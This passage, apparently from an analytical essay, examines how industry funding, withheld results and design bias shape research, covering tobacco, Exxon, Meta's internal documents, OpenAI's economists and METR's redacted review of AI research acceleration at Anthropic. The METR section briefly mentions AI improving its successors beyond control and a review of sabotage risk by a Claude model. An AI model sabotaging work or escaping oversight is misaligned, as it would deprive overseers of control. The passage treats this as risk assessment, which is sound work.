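The company's money therefore adds both data from methods that favour the drug and researchers who use those methods. The more the company spent, the less likely the group was to settle on giving no drug. Researchers in the simulation can't be corrupted, because the program has no step in which funding changes their beliefs or methods. If everyone starts with the same method, the company has nobody to prefer and its money has no effect. But when methods varied, the group often settled on the worse option even without a company, so it is poor evidence of selective funding that a field has reached a wrong and convenient answer.

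Independent public funding, the usual remedy, can make things worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that rewards anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. About half the researchers without company money reach that mark, since their output is spread evenly between 50 and 100. With 20 extra trials funded by the company, about nine in ten do, so the public funder also supports most of the researchers the company favours. The group did much better when the public funder ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

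A simulation with invented numbers can show that selective funding could mislead a field of honest researchers, but not how often it does. Scholars disagree about whether partnerships between universities and industry do more good than harm. According to *What, Me Worry?* (2021), science policy research has concluded that they are generally beneficial, while almost all philosophers of science regard them as corrosive. The two groups may be considering different effects, since a partnership could produce more papers and patents while narrowing the range of methods in a field.

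### The reviews of passive smoking

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent).

The odds of a reassuring conclusion were 29 to 2 for reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties and 10 to 65 for other reviews, an odds ratio of about 94. Barnes and Bero put the ratio at 88 after adjusting for review quality and some other differences. The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviewers with ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That misreads the odds ratio. Reviewers with ties found no harm in 94 per cent of their reviews,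 only about seven times the 13 per cent for other reviewers. The ratio is also imprecise, because only two reviews by authors with ties found harm.

Even so, the gap is very large, and the reviewers were all writing about the same body of research. The study can't show whether the industry bought these conclusions or picked authors who already held them. Ten of the 39 reassuring reviews came from authors with no known tie to the industry, so treating a reassuring conclusion as proof of payment would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Readers could rarely check, because three-quarters of the reviews didn't disclose their funding.

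### An audit of social media research

Outsiders can now find many of the industry ties that papers don't disclose. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They used a public research database and company grant announcements to look for every year in which Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded an author, or their staff had co-written a paper with one. They checked each funding and employment tie by hand. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period covered by the journal's competing-interest rules, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

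| What Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers in which a reader could find any tie to a company | 20% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% |
| Disclosable ties among the 227 papers that declare no competing interests | 42% |
| Authors with a tie | 21% |
| Academic editors with a tie (of 80) | 34% |
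| Named peer reviewers with a tie (of 82) | 30% |

Half of the papers had ties although only a fifth of the authors did, because a few people held most of the ties and wrote many of the papers. For each author, Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years of funding from or collaboration with each company. The average total per author was 1.27 and the maximum was 33, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years counted. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.92. Authors with six or more papers in the set almost always had a tie. Selective funding would produce this pattern, but so would companies wanting to work with the best-known people. Prolific authors also have more co-authors, which gives them more chances of a tie.

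Editors with ties handled 35 per cent of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers mentioned those ties. About one in nine of the papers these editors handled came from their own current or recent co-authors. That is only a handful of papers, but the audit found no such case among editors without ties.

Most reviewers are anonymous, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that they resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, and that each paper had two reviewers. A paper would then have a roughly even chance of having at least one reviewer with a tie (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). After including known ties among authors or editors, they estimate that about 80 per cent of papers had a tie somewhere between writing and acceptance. They conclude that at most one paper in five was independent of industry influence. This goes a little further than their evidence, because a tie is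 an opportunity for influence and may have had no effect.

But they probably missed many ties. The public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which the editors' CVs listed company funding, and the researchers couldn't see share ownership, consulting or unrestricted gifts at all.

The papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, in citations, news and policy documents. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics by the earlier work they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests how they respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This fits a worry that several of the same researchers had raised earlier in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), where the example is a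 study in which Facebook argued that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation.

But ties were no more or less common than expected in the other three topics, one of which was mental health, an obvious place to look for signs that companies were steering researchers away from embarrassing subjects. The audit could still have missed an effect there, since it compared topics and not findings. It also doesn't cover less prestigious journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that it shows an association and doesn't establish whether company money changed what people studied or went to people already studying it. They have also withheld their data to protect the people in it, so nobody else can easily check the matches.

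The missing declarations look more like carelessness than concealment. The 2025 article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues mentions authors who acknowledged a company's money and declared no competing interests in the same paper. The auditors also have industry ties, which they declare at length. Google and Meta each paid for accommodation at a conference that one or more of them attended, and two of them belong to a centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

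### The same audit in AI safety

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared large technology companies to tobacco companies. It argued that the technology companies used academic funding to look responsible, influence research questions and find receptive academics. Several groups have since counted industry ties in AI research, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

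Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers that acknowledged industry money at ten leading AI conferences. The share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, when their data end. From 2018 to 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one author who worked at a company on 28 per cent of 58,687 papers about language technology, and on more than a third of those from 2024. At ACL and EMNLP, the field's two largest conferences, acknowledgements indicate industry money in 11 per cent of papers, whereas author affiliations show company ties in 32 and 35 per cent, though the affiliation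 figures cover a longer period.

If an audit of AI safety also counted past employment, recent co-authors and earlier grants, as the social media audit did, it would very likely find a rate well above a third. The auditors could infer little about bias from that rate unless they also recorded what each paper studied and concluded.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of topics. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers about safety or reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and wrote little about what happens afterwards. Only 4 per cent of all the companies' papers dealt with areas such as misinformation, medicine, finance, persuasion or copyright. Strauss and colleagues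 blame commercial incentives and, in part, a philosophy that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present harms.

However, the figure for the universities was 6 per cent, so most of the neglect is common to both groups. The detailed counts are also less damning than the summary. Misinformation came up in about 15 of every 1,000 university papers and 5 of every 1,000 company papers, which fits the theory that companies avoid awkward subjects. But the two groups wrote about persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour at nearly the same rate, and the companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors twice as often as the universities. Companies have reason to keep quiet about those errors because they can lead to lawsuits, but also reason to study them because they annoy customers. The counts come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and cover only what the companies chose to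 publish.

When academia and industry both neglect a harm, it is harder to tell whether funding is the cause. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten about threats to users' thinking or mental health. None concerned deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. The companies' technical reports also paid little attention to these threats. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow an agenda set by industry, but they list four other possible explanations: regulation covers other harms first, companies work on what makes users trust a product, offensive text is easier to recognise than a slow decline in skill, and researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. The last two would apply even if companies did not fund universities.

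None of these studies documents an AI company funding researchers because they were sceptical of AI risk, and none was designed to look for this. Evidence of it would have to be something like Winkle's cancelled contracts or the funding applications a company rejected. Outsiders could gather partial evidence by comparing what grant recipients published before they were funded with the earlier work of similar researchers who received no grant.

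A developer could fund research on distant catastrophes to draw attention from the harm its products do now, or research on present harms to make catastrophe seem a fringe concern. Financial interests can also encourage researchers to overstate risks. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They disclose that several of the recommendations could expand the market for what Irregular sells. This gives them an incentive to exaggerate but isn't evidence that they did, and few papers on either side of the argument disclose interests this clearly.

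Software could do some of the counting. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry*, ran a program called InfluenceMapper on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. At least 98 per cent of the links it reported between an organisation and a study were real, though it was less accurate about individual authors. That figure doesn't measure how many links the program missed. The program also reads only what authors disclose, so in the social media papers it could have found the disclosed 20 per cent but not the full 49 per cent.

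AI papers often contain fewer declarations of interest for such a program to read. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the association behind ACL and EMNLP did not require authors to declare their interests. Some recent papers use a stricter checklist. The one in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) covers funding, computing power, access to models, past jobs, shares and relatives at companies with a stake in language models, whether or not the authors think any of it mattered. An audit could use the collection of AI safety research in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which draws on 35 labs. These include developers such as Anthropic and Google, so an auditor would have to separate their employees from the other authors.

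### When nearly everyone has a tie

Barnes and Bero could measure the effect of ties to the tobacco industry because 75 of their 106 reviews came from people without any. If every author had had ties, Barnes and Bero would still have found that 39 of the 106 reviews were reassuring, but they could not have told whether the ties made a difference. Ties would also no longer be a warning sign, because they would be as common in honest disputes as in manufactured ones.

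AI safety could approach that point through small favours. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI or the computing power to run it, six of them run by AI developers. Anthropic alone has announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientific research groups. If free access counts as a tie, a large part of the field may soon have one. An audit that relied on lists of awards would also count some that made no difference. For example, Lavinda received a 25-person workspace but needed the university's permission to use it under its policy, and had no substantive answer 18 days after asking.

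Researchers without ties to AI companies may become too unusual to serve as a comparison long before every researcher has such ties. Some will have avoided the companies because they distrust them, some will lack the access needed to do the same work, and others will depend on philanthropists who have their own views.

An auditor could still compare company employees with people who only received free credits, or a developer's findings about its own model with a rival's findings about it. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following researchers from before they join a company to afterwards, which could help to separate selection from a change of mind; someone like Morganroth would show no change.

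Some independent research is also cheap. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used about $70 of model access, which one author paid for from a Swiss National Science Foundation grant. That was enough to query finished models, but not to examine information that only the developers hold.

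## Withheld and selectively published results

Only the company knows the results of studies it chose not to publish. A company can mislead people by publishing some true results and withholding others, without anyone falsifying data or running a bad study. It can also do this without running any studies, by publicising the ones it likes from other people's work.

### A model of selective sharing

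Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated both methods. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company's money changed what the scientists came to believe. Here the company leaves the scientists alone and works only on the people who listen to them. The simulation has three groups:

1. Scientists compare an old option, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, such as 55 per cent of the time. They don't know whether the new option is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round they try whichever they currently favour, share the results and update their beliefs, much as Holman and Bruner's researchers did.
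2. Policymakers run no experiments. They start out doubtful, giving the new option a 25 per cent chance on average of being the better one, and learn from some of the scientists.
3. A propagandist wants the policymakers to stick with the old option. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to every policymaker only those in which the new option did badly.

In the tobacco case, the old option would be to leave cigarettes alone and the new one to act against them. Weatherall and colleagues looked only at simulation runs in which every scientist became more than 99 per cent sure of the right answer. Without a propagandist, the policymakers' confidence in that answer lagged slightly behind the scientists'. With one, the policymakers often became nearly certain of the wrong answer, although every result they had heard was real.

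The propagandist succeeds because experiments sometimes come out wrong by chance. If the new option works 55 per cent of the time and a scientist tries it ten times, there is about a 26 per cent chance that failures will outnumber successes. That chance falls to about 13 per cent with 100 tries and below 0.1 per cent with 1,000. The propagandist can therefore find plenty of genuine but misleading results to pass on when studies are small, but almost none when they are very large.

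Suppose 20 scientists each try the new option ten times a round, and a policymaker's opinion depends on the number of successes minus the number of failures. On average, an experiment produces one more success than failure. In about a quarter of experiments, failures outnumber successes, by about three on average. The propagandist can therefore pass on about five results each round, with a total of about 16 more failures than successes. A policymaker who hears directly from 16 of the 20 scientists will slowly come round to the truth, but one who hears from only 15 will drift away from it.

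That calculation counts some bad results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If policymakers recognised the repeats, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without double counting, and found that the propagandist was weaker but the pattern was similar.

Hiring more scientists doesn't necessarily help. If policymakers can listen to only a few, a bigger field mainly gives the propagandist more flukes to choose from. A long scientific debate helps scientists avoid settling on a wrong answer too early, but it can also be bad for the public, because the propagandist keeps sending out results until the debate ends.

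In a second version, the propagandist runs honest experiments and publishes only those that favour the old option. The best strategy is to make each experiment as small as possible. With enough resources for 1,000 tries, the propagandist could run 1,000 experiments of one try each and publish only the 450 or so failures, making the new option appear never to work. A single experiment with 1,000 tries would almost certainly give the right answer, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. In this version, having more independent scientists always helps, because the propagandist can't use their results.

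A journalist can do something similar by accident. When the policymakers got all their news from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, they accepted the truth more slowly.

The policymakers in the simulation naively treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. Real officials know that lobbyists choose their evidence, but to correct for this they would also need to know how many results the lobbyist had to choose from.

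### How many studies did the company run?

Suppose a product is harmful, and each study has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the harm. Independent groups run 10 studies and publish them all. The company runs 20 and publishes only those that found no harm.

| | Studies run | Found harm | Found nothing | Papers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Company | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10, none finding harm |
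| Total | 30 | 15 | 15 | 20, of which 5 find harm |

Half of all the studies found harm, but only a quarter of the papers did.

Withholding studies damages the evidence more than a reader would guess from these fractions. Suppose a study finds harm 50 per cent of the time if the product is harmful and 5 per cent of the time if it is harmless. A paper that finds harm is then ten times as likely if the harm is real, and a paper that finds nothing is about half as likely (50 per cent against 95). Together, the ten independent papers give odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour of real harm. A reader who adds the company's ten papers and takes them at face value gets odds of less than 7 to 1. All 30 studies would have given odds of tens of billions to 1.

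A company that published only the studies that found no harm might get caught. If each study had an even chance of finding harm, ten papers in a row that found none would happen by luck about once in 1,000 times. But the company could also publish four of its studies that did find harm. Luck alone would produce four or fewer such results in 14 about 9 per cent of the time. Even then, only nine of the 24 published papers would find harm. Outsiders also don't know the true chance of detection, and the company could reply that its studies were less sensitive than the others, or that the others were badly done. Medical researchers now register many trials before they begin because outsiders otherwise can't tell how many studies were run, which in this case was 20 by the company.

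Social media companies seldom disclose how many remedies they tried before publishing a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. Facebook had dealt with hate speech since its early days and had presumably tried other remedies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper by its staff about one that failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the bans were Facebook's first attempt or the first that worked. The bans may not have caused the decline, since hate speech rose and then fell on every platform in that period.

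### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's scientists began studying global warming in the 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections those scientists made or recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, and their forecasts were at least as good as those of academic and government researchers.

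The company's public statements were very different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".

Exxon's scientists published some of their climate research in journals, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues oversimplify a little when they count Exxon among the companies that chose not to disclose their findings. A climate scientist could have read that research, but most people who saw the advertisement would not have. The company was selective mainly about what it showed the public, which is close to what the propagandist does in the simulation. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. Still, its scientists' projections are unusually good evidence of what it had reason to believe, and historians could compare them with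 its advertisements only because old company documents survived and became public.

### The Meta documents

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is facing lawsuits over harm to young users. In October 2026, internal documents that the company had tried to keep confidential became public. American companies can usually withhold private communications with their lawyers from a court. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, accuses Meta of copying lawyers into risky correspondence so that it could claim this protection. The plaintiffs' lawyers made a similar complaint and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, as evidence of the company's attitude. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again.

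Meta's researchers wanted to work with the University of Chicago to follow young people's mental health over a long period. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes one of them complaining that "Legal is trying to block or redesign" the study. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve it if it included only positive outcomes, and whether they were right that the lawyers would reject any long-term study. O'Connor, one of the philosophers behind the simulation, is a committed critic of the company, but the quotations are hard to explain away.

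Blocking a study before it starts serves a company better than withholding the results of a finished one. A blocked study has no results for an employee to leak or a court to demand, and it would not appear in a count of the studies the company had begun. The only trace is the earlier argument over whether to run it, which in this case the researchers happened to have in writing.

The documents also describe a plan to work with the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the American government, on a review of social media and young people's mental health. Meta hoped to "get credit" for proposing the review and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If it couldn't influence the Academies enough, it would turn to another group and make sure nobody evaluated its products' features. The plan is evidence of what Meta wanted, but not that the Academies agreed to any of it.

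The press took most interest in a plan to discredit Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in anxiety among teenagers. Dellinger (2026), in *Meta Considered a 'Whisper Campaign' to Discredit Its Biggest Critic*, quotes shorthand notes that appear to come from a meeting on 7 March 2023. They include a suggestion to "turn other academics against Haidt" and a "whisper strategy" for getting doubts about his research into the media. According to notes from the next day, Curtiss Cobb, then a vice president of research, was to work out how to make academics disavow Haidt. The same notes include the line "can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them". One idea was to get "Gellman" to write a "take-down piece". This was probably the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had criticised Haidt's work.

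Gelman says nobody from Meta ever contacted him about Haidt. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, denies that Meta funds her research or ever approached her to shape what she says about it. According to boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of the plan. Nothing in the notes contradicts them. Haidt had critics before Meta thought of using them, just as some scientists doubted the cancer link before John Hill's staff went looking for them.

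The notes are therefore strong evidence that Meta wanted to manufacture doubt about Haidt's research, but poor evidence about whether the research is any good. They have also made it harder for honest critics to challenge his work. Heer (2026) points out in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* that Haidt may be wrong, but that this will now be difficult to discuss.

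Meta did not respond when Dellinger asked for comment. Four staff members had earlier given Congress documents to support their claim that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality headsets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta responded to those allegations by saying any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Privacy is a proper reason to delete some data about children, but it would not explain why lawyers objected to a long-term study that a university was helping to run. However, a lawyer who expected a lawsuit might object to almost any research on the subject, whatever it was likely to find.

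A company's leaders may not know what data its lawyers have removed. At a jury trial in California, the states suing Meta revealed that Instagram's lawyers had deleted data from a presentation on teenage safety before showing it to the chief executive, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He replied that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. If he was telling the truth, any reassurance he gave the public could have been sincere.

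### Economic research at OpenAI

Nobody has obtained comparable documents from an AI developer. The closest evidence is testimony from people who have worked at one. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the damage AI could do to the economy, citing four people familiar with the matter. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its research team, had left that September, describing in a parting message a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

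OpenAI answered that its economists do rigorous work that helps the public understand how AI is changing the economy, including where it may cause disruption. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it was putting AI into the world, it should also build solutions to the problems it studied.

Both accounts could be true. Cunningham was in a position to see which projects stalled, so his account is better evidence than a reader's observation that the company's papers are optimistic. But researchers commonly complain that managers won't let them publish, and sometimes managers refuse because the work isn't ready. A list of the studies OpenAI's economists had begun, and what happened to each, would help settle the matter.

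### What Anthropic redacted

The evaluator METR came closer to having such a list at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because an AI that improves its successors could make progress too fast to control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

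They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup.

Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". However, the evaluators kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether their findings depended on it. They published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

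Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help its rivals, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development should not want them to have it. But the same details would help the public judge how close the company is to losing control of the process. Redaction alone is almost useless as a warning sign, because a company that wanted only to protect its methods could black out the same paragraph as one that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

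A better test may be whether the redactions make the danger look smaller. Here they didn't hide the alarming conclusion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read as a sign that AI might take over its own improvement within a year. Leaving that conclusion in is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted to play down the risk. A cynic could still argue that rapid progress impresses investors, and that the missing evidence would have made it look less impressive. Readers can't rule this out from the published report, because the evaluators said that much of what they saw was open to more than one interpretation.

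It also matters whether a rival could use what the company left out. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

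That admission of uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped another developer build anything, and Anthropic let the evaluators discuss it three months later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models then in use was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a possibility that the public wording made harder to see.

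Even so, the wording may have been honest. The private report also said that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "not yet" may have been the company's best guess. An outsider can fairly conclude that the summary left out an important doubt. Nobody could have detected the omission from the public version alone.

Reviewers who can read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report are much better placed than the public to judge the redactions, provided that doing so is part of their job. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text and covered the redactions in its review. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right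 to leave them out. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed both reports would probably assume it had checked the omissions in each.

Reviewers also depend on the developer to tell them what exists. Although they can object to a redaction in a document they have read, they can't object to the omission of a test result they don't know about. Results withheld from both reviewers and the public are nearly impossible to detect without a leak, a subpoena or a reliable count of the tests the developer began. Even a subpoena would have recovered little from Meta's long-term study of teenagers if the lawyers had stopped it by telephone.

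## Studies designed so that harm is unlikely to show

A company has no need to withhold a study that was unlikely to find harm. A study has design bias when the choice of sample, measure, duration or statistical threshold makes one result more likely before any data are collected. For example, some bisphenol A studies used rats with little sensitivity to oestrogen. A design that suits the sponsor is, by itself, a weak warning sign. A better one is uneven strictness, which occurs when the same people hold evidence of a product's harms to a higher standard than evidence of its benefits, or criticise only unwelcome studies for flaws that all studies in the field share.

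### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users with outside academics. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 19,857 Facebook users to give up the site, 27 per cent of them for six weeks and the rest for one. Afterwards they asked people how they had voted, counting a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by an estimated 0.026, equivalent to 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote.

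If leaving Facebook made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 1.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.015). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5 per cent. But Allcott and colleagues tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, and 16 independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. They therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It raised the figure for the Trump vote to 0.076, above their threshold of 0.05.

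Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Facebook's researchers had used looser significance thresholds when they looked for benefits. A 2010 study of well-being counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, and a 2012 study that credited Facebook with raising voter turnout used the usual 0.05. The Trump result would have passed both. A real effect with a 50 per cent chance of passing at 0.05 has a 62 per cent chance at 0.1 but only a 27 per cent chance at 0.01. A company that tested benefits at 0.1 and harms at 0.01 would therefore be more than twice as likely to detect a benefit of this size as an equally large harm.

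The comparison is weaker evidence of uneven strictness than it looks, though, because different teams wrote the papers more than a decade apart, and social scientists became much more careful about multiple tests in between. Allcott and colleagues registered their threshold before they had any data and applied it to every outcome, whether or not the result favored Facebook. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block any result. They mentioned the near miss in the paper's summary, and Gentzkow told a seminar that the effect was "not tiny", according to Nieman Lab. A fairer test would be to check which thresholds Meta's researchers use now when they study benefits.

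The experiment's short length may have obscured any harm more than the threshold did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that polarisation and depression build up over years of use and are unlikely to disappear during a break of a few weeks. They also compare someone who leaves while everyone else stays to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Allcott and colleagues gave much the same warnings about their own work.

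The academics also needed Meta's approval for every experiment, an arrangement that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called "independence by permission". Wagner recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that Meta ruled out ideas that would have needed new engineering. Cost may have been the reason.

A restriction in a newer project is harder to excuse. Meta agreed to give four academic labs data on its teenage users but barred them from asking what those teenagers had seen. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's own researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems and 3.3 per cent of other teenagers' feeds. Under the restriction, the labs could not detect any harm from such material. Privacy may be the reason for the rule, but Meta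 already knew that the content teenagers saw was a promising place to look for harm.

### Sixty-three temporary changes

In another experiment in the election project, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They reported in *Science* that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed. But Facebook had changed the algorithm partway through the experiment by introducing 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

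Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in this period. They concluded that the temporary measures could explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage. They couldn't say exactly how much, because they defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues and the dates only partly matched. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the episode to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution. The deactivation experiment probably avoided most of this problem, because its participants got their accounts back on 4 November.

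Guess and colleagues replied that they stood by their conclusions. They said they had compared the time-ordered feed with the algorithm in use during the study and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

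If Wagner is right, Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far in calling the measures secret. Facebook also had an urgent reason to introduce them, and no evidence has emerged that it timed them to improve the study's results. But the paper's readers needed to know about the measures, and according to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned them.

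Meta's publicity then claimed more than the researchers had. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, one of the project's first four papers, reports that cutting the like-minded content 23,377 users saw by about a third had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. This is good evidence about a modest change over about three months, but poor evidence about years of use. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta stressed that it had no power to restrict the findings. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, presented the four papers as further support for the view that there is "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* objects that this went well beyond the findings.

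### Criticism aimed at one side

A company can also apply strict standards only to the outside studies it dislikes. Most research on air pollution compares people who happen to breathe different air, because researchers may not assign people to breathe dirty air for 20 years. A critic can therefore dispute almost any of these studies by saying that correlation is not causation.

Software could soon generate that objection on a large scale. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, is funding an AI tool that reviews pollution studies and is meant to separate correlation from causation, according to Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt*. Its developer, Tony Cox, is a risk analyst and former Trump adviser. Emails obtained by a watchdog group show him working closely with industry, including Exxon and Chevron. Critics fear that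 the tool will automate an old tactic for sowing doubt, and it could produce objections faster than scientists could answer them.

Some researchers overstate causation, and a program that caught them would be useful whoever paid for it. A fair trial would run it with equal care on studies that found a chemical harmless. These studies often have small samples, short follow-up and crude measures of exposure, all of which can hide a real harm. A program that checked only for false claims of harm would miss these weaknesses. The program that DeBono and colleagues built to find industry ties would be just as one-sided if campaigners ran it only on papers that found no harm.

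Uneven strictness can also come from a respectable preference for experiments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that prominent reviews of social media research dismiss evidence of harm because it doesn't come from experiments. Experiments often provide better evidence, but almost no one except the platform companies and their partners can run them on the platforms.

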